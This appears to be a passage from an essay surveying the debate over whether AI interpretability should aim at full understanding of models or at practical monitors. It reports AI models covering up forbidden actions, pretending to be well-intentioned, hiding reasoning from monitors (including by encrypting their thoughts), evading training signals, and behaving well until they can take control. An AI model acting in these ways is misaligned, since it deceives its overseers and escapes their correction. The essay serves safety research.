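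Anthropic's team announced its own change in priorities in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

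One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

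Another reason is the need to investigate past misbehaviour. Lindsey mentions cyber attacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

These reasons concern what safety work needs now, and they don't imply that full understanding is impossible. An investigator can establish what caused one action without a list of all the model's concepts. Monitoring is more demanding, because a monitor has to recognise forms of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

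### The case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving two main reasons. The first is that some hypotheses are very hard to tell apart by observing a model's behaviour, such as that it is well-intentioned or that it is only pretending to be. Gao compares the available methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and says a proper debugger can suddenly reveal several wrong assumptions the programmer had not noticed.

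Gao's other reason is that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, like someone who fixes a program by toggling settings until the fault disappears.

Gao also thinks the field is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it does this by training new models that are easier to interpret, so the results are harder to compare with those from existing models.

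One of Gao's proposed tests replaces a feature's real values with values predicted from its explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. This tests extent, because a label that leaves out some of a feature's cases would predict the wrong values for them. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this sort that Gao's group can devise. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

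A reader of Gao's essay objected that models inherit too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question wouldn't solve this, because a perfect answer, even one that only claims something is present, also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. But few decisions need a perfect answer. Anthropic didn't have to rule out every hidden structure in Sonnet 4.5 to learn that its tests were unreliable.

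Another reader defended Gao's aim, arguing that there is a limit to how well partial methods can work. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, they encourage models whose misbehaviour doesn't trigger the signal. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead, and might be harder to evade. A third reader worried that an AI could encrypt its thoughts. A monitor would then flag nothing, but somebody with a nearly complete account would at least notice that part of the model remained unexplained.

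The newest evidence for the ambitious side comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that neurons are the right units of analysis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

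On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things picked them up in small steps. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this idea during talks about acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership.

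If Cammarata is right, the first step of enumerative safety becomes much easier. Researchers have to extract SAE features and can't be sure they have them all, but they know exactly how many neurons a model has. Still, listing every neuron wouldn't identify every concept. Shone and Dunlap report that models store facts across many neurons. And even if researchers explained 98% of a million neurons, 20,000 would remain unexplained.

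The range of inputs each concept covers also remains uncertain. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons that respond to a single concept depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

### Is the whole project misguided?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the ambitious aim altogether. It argues that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following each molecule. It recommends representation engineering, which starts from high-level patterns across many neurons and uses them to measure and change properties such as honesty.

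The article also argues that nobody could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, because if that were possible, the model could probably have been much smaller. This is a good reason not to expect a short explanation, but enumerative safety doesn't need one. Its list of concepts could have millions of entries, provided that people or other AI systems could check each entry and how the entries work together.

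Its argument about edge cases is more damaging. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers. A simplified account will leave those situations out, and risks often arise in them. testingthewaters cites a Goodfire result that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. That average could hide large effects on a few rare inputs.

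The same argument applies to the approach that AI Frontiers prefers. A direction for honesty can also fail on unfamiliar cases, as the deception probes did on role-plays. Researchers who start from high-level patterns don't have to list every mechanism, but this doesn't show them in which cases each pattern holds.

AI Frontiers also calls the returns on a decade of research "roughly nonexistent". One of its examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from the same year, had already argued that the field's explanations accounted for too little of models' performance.

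The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came after the AI Frontiers article and count against its verdict on interpretability as a whole. They give less support to the mechanistic programme, because subtracting a direction from Sonnet's activations is close to the representation engineering that the article recommends and did not require reverse-engineering the model.

DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also drew criticism from the opposite side. In the replies, one reader argued that nobody could have predicted the practical uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that a field that plans only for near-term impact will miss such discoveries. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI without solving the whole problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that when researchers judge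 work by its results on tasks, research survives if it beats simpler methods, whether or not it produces understanding.

### Which disagreements depend on completeness?

Researchers disagree about whether a complete account is possible. Nanda and colleagues point to persistent error and self-repair as obstacles, while Cammarata answers that researchers were studying the wrong units. Better evidence about neurons could settle part of this dispute, such as whether the unexplained few per cent keeps shrinking, but not whether the explanations hold on inputs nobody has tried.

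Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the decision. One well-supported finding can justify delaying a model's release or repeating its tests. Releasing the model requires some confidence that it contains nothing seriously dangerous, and a partial search can justify only as much confidence as its success rate allows.

Developers already release models without proof of safety, so much of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. If developers can notice and correct most failures, monitoring and investigation may be enough. They are much less reassuring if a single failure could be irreversible, as with a model that behaves well until it can take control. Setting aside the messy tail, as Nanda and colleagues are willing to do, is also safer if dangerous behaviour comes mainly from the legible structure, but nobody has shown that it does.

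The disagreement about time is separate from the one about completeness. Someone could believe that full understanding is possible and necessary, and still work on monitors because they expect it to come too late. AI Frontiers reports that Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The reader who thought partial methods have a ceiling judged the ambitious projects by what they might achieve with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Cammarata likewise imagines AI agents running experiments on neurons at scale. This could make it practical to check millions of entries, but people would still need a way to measure how often the agents miss something.
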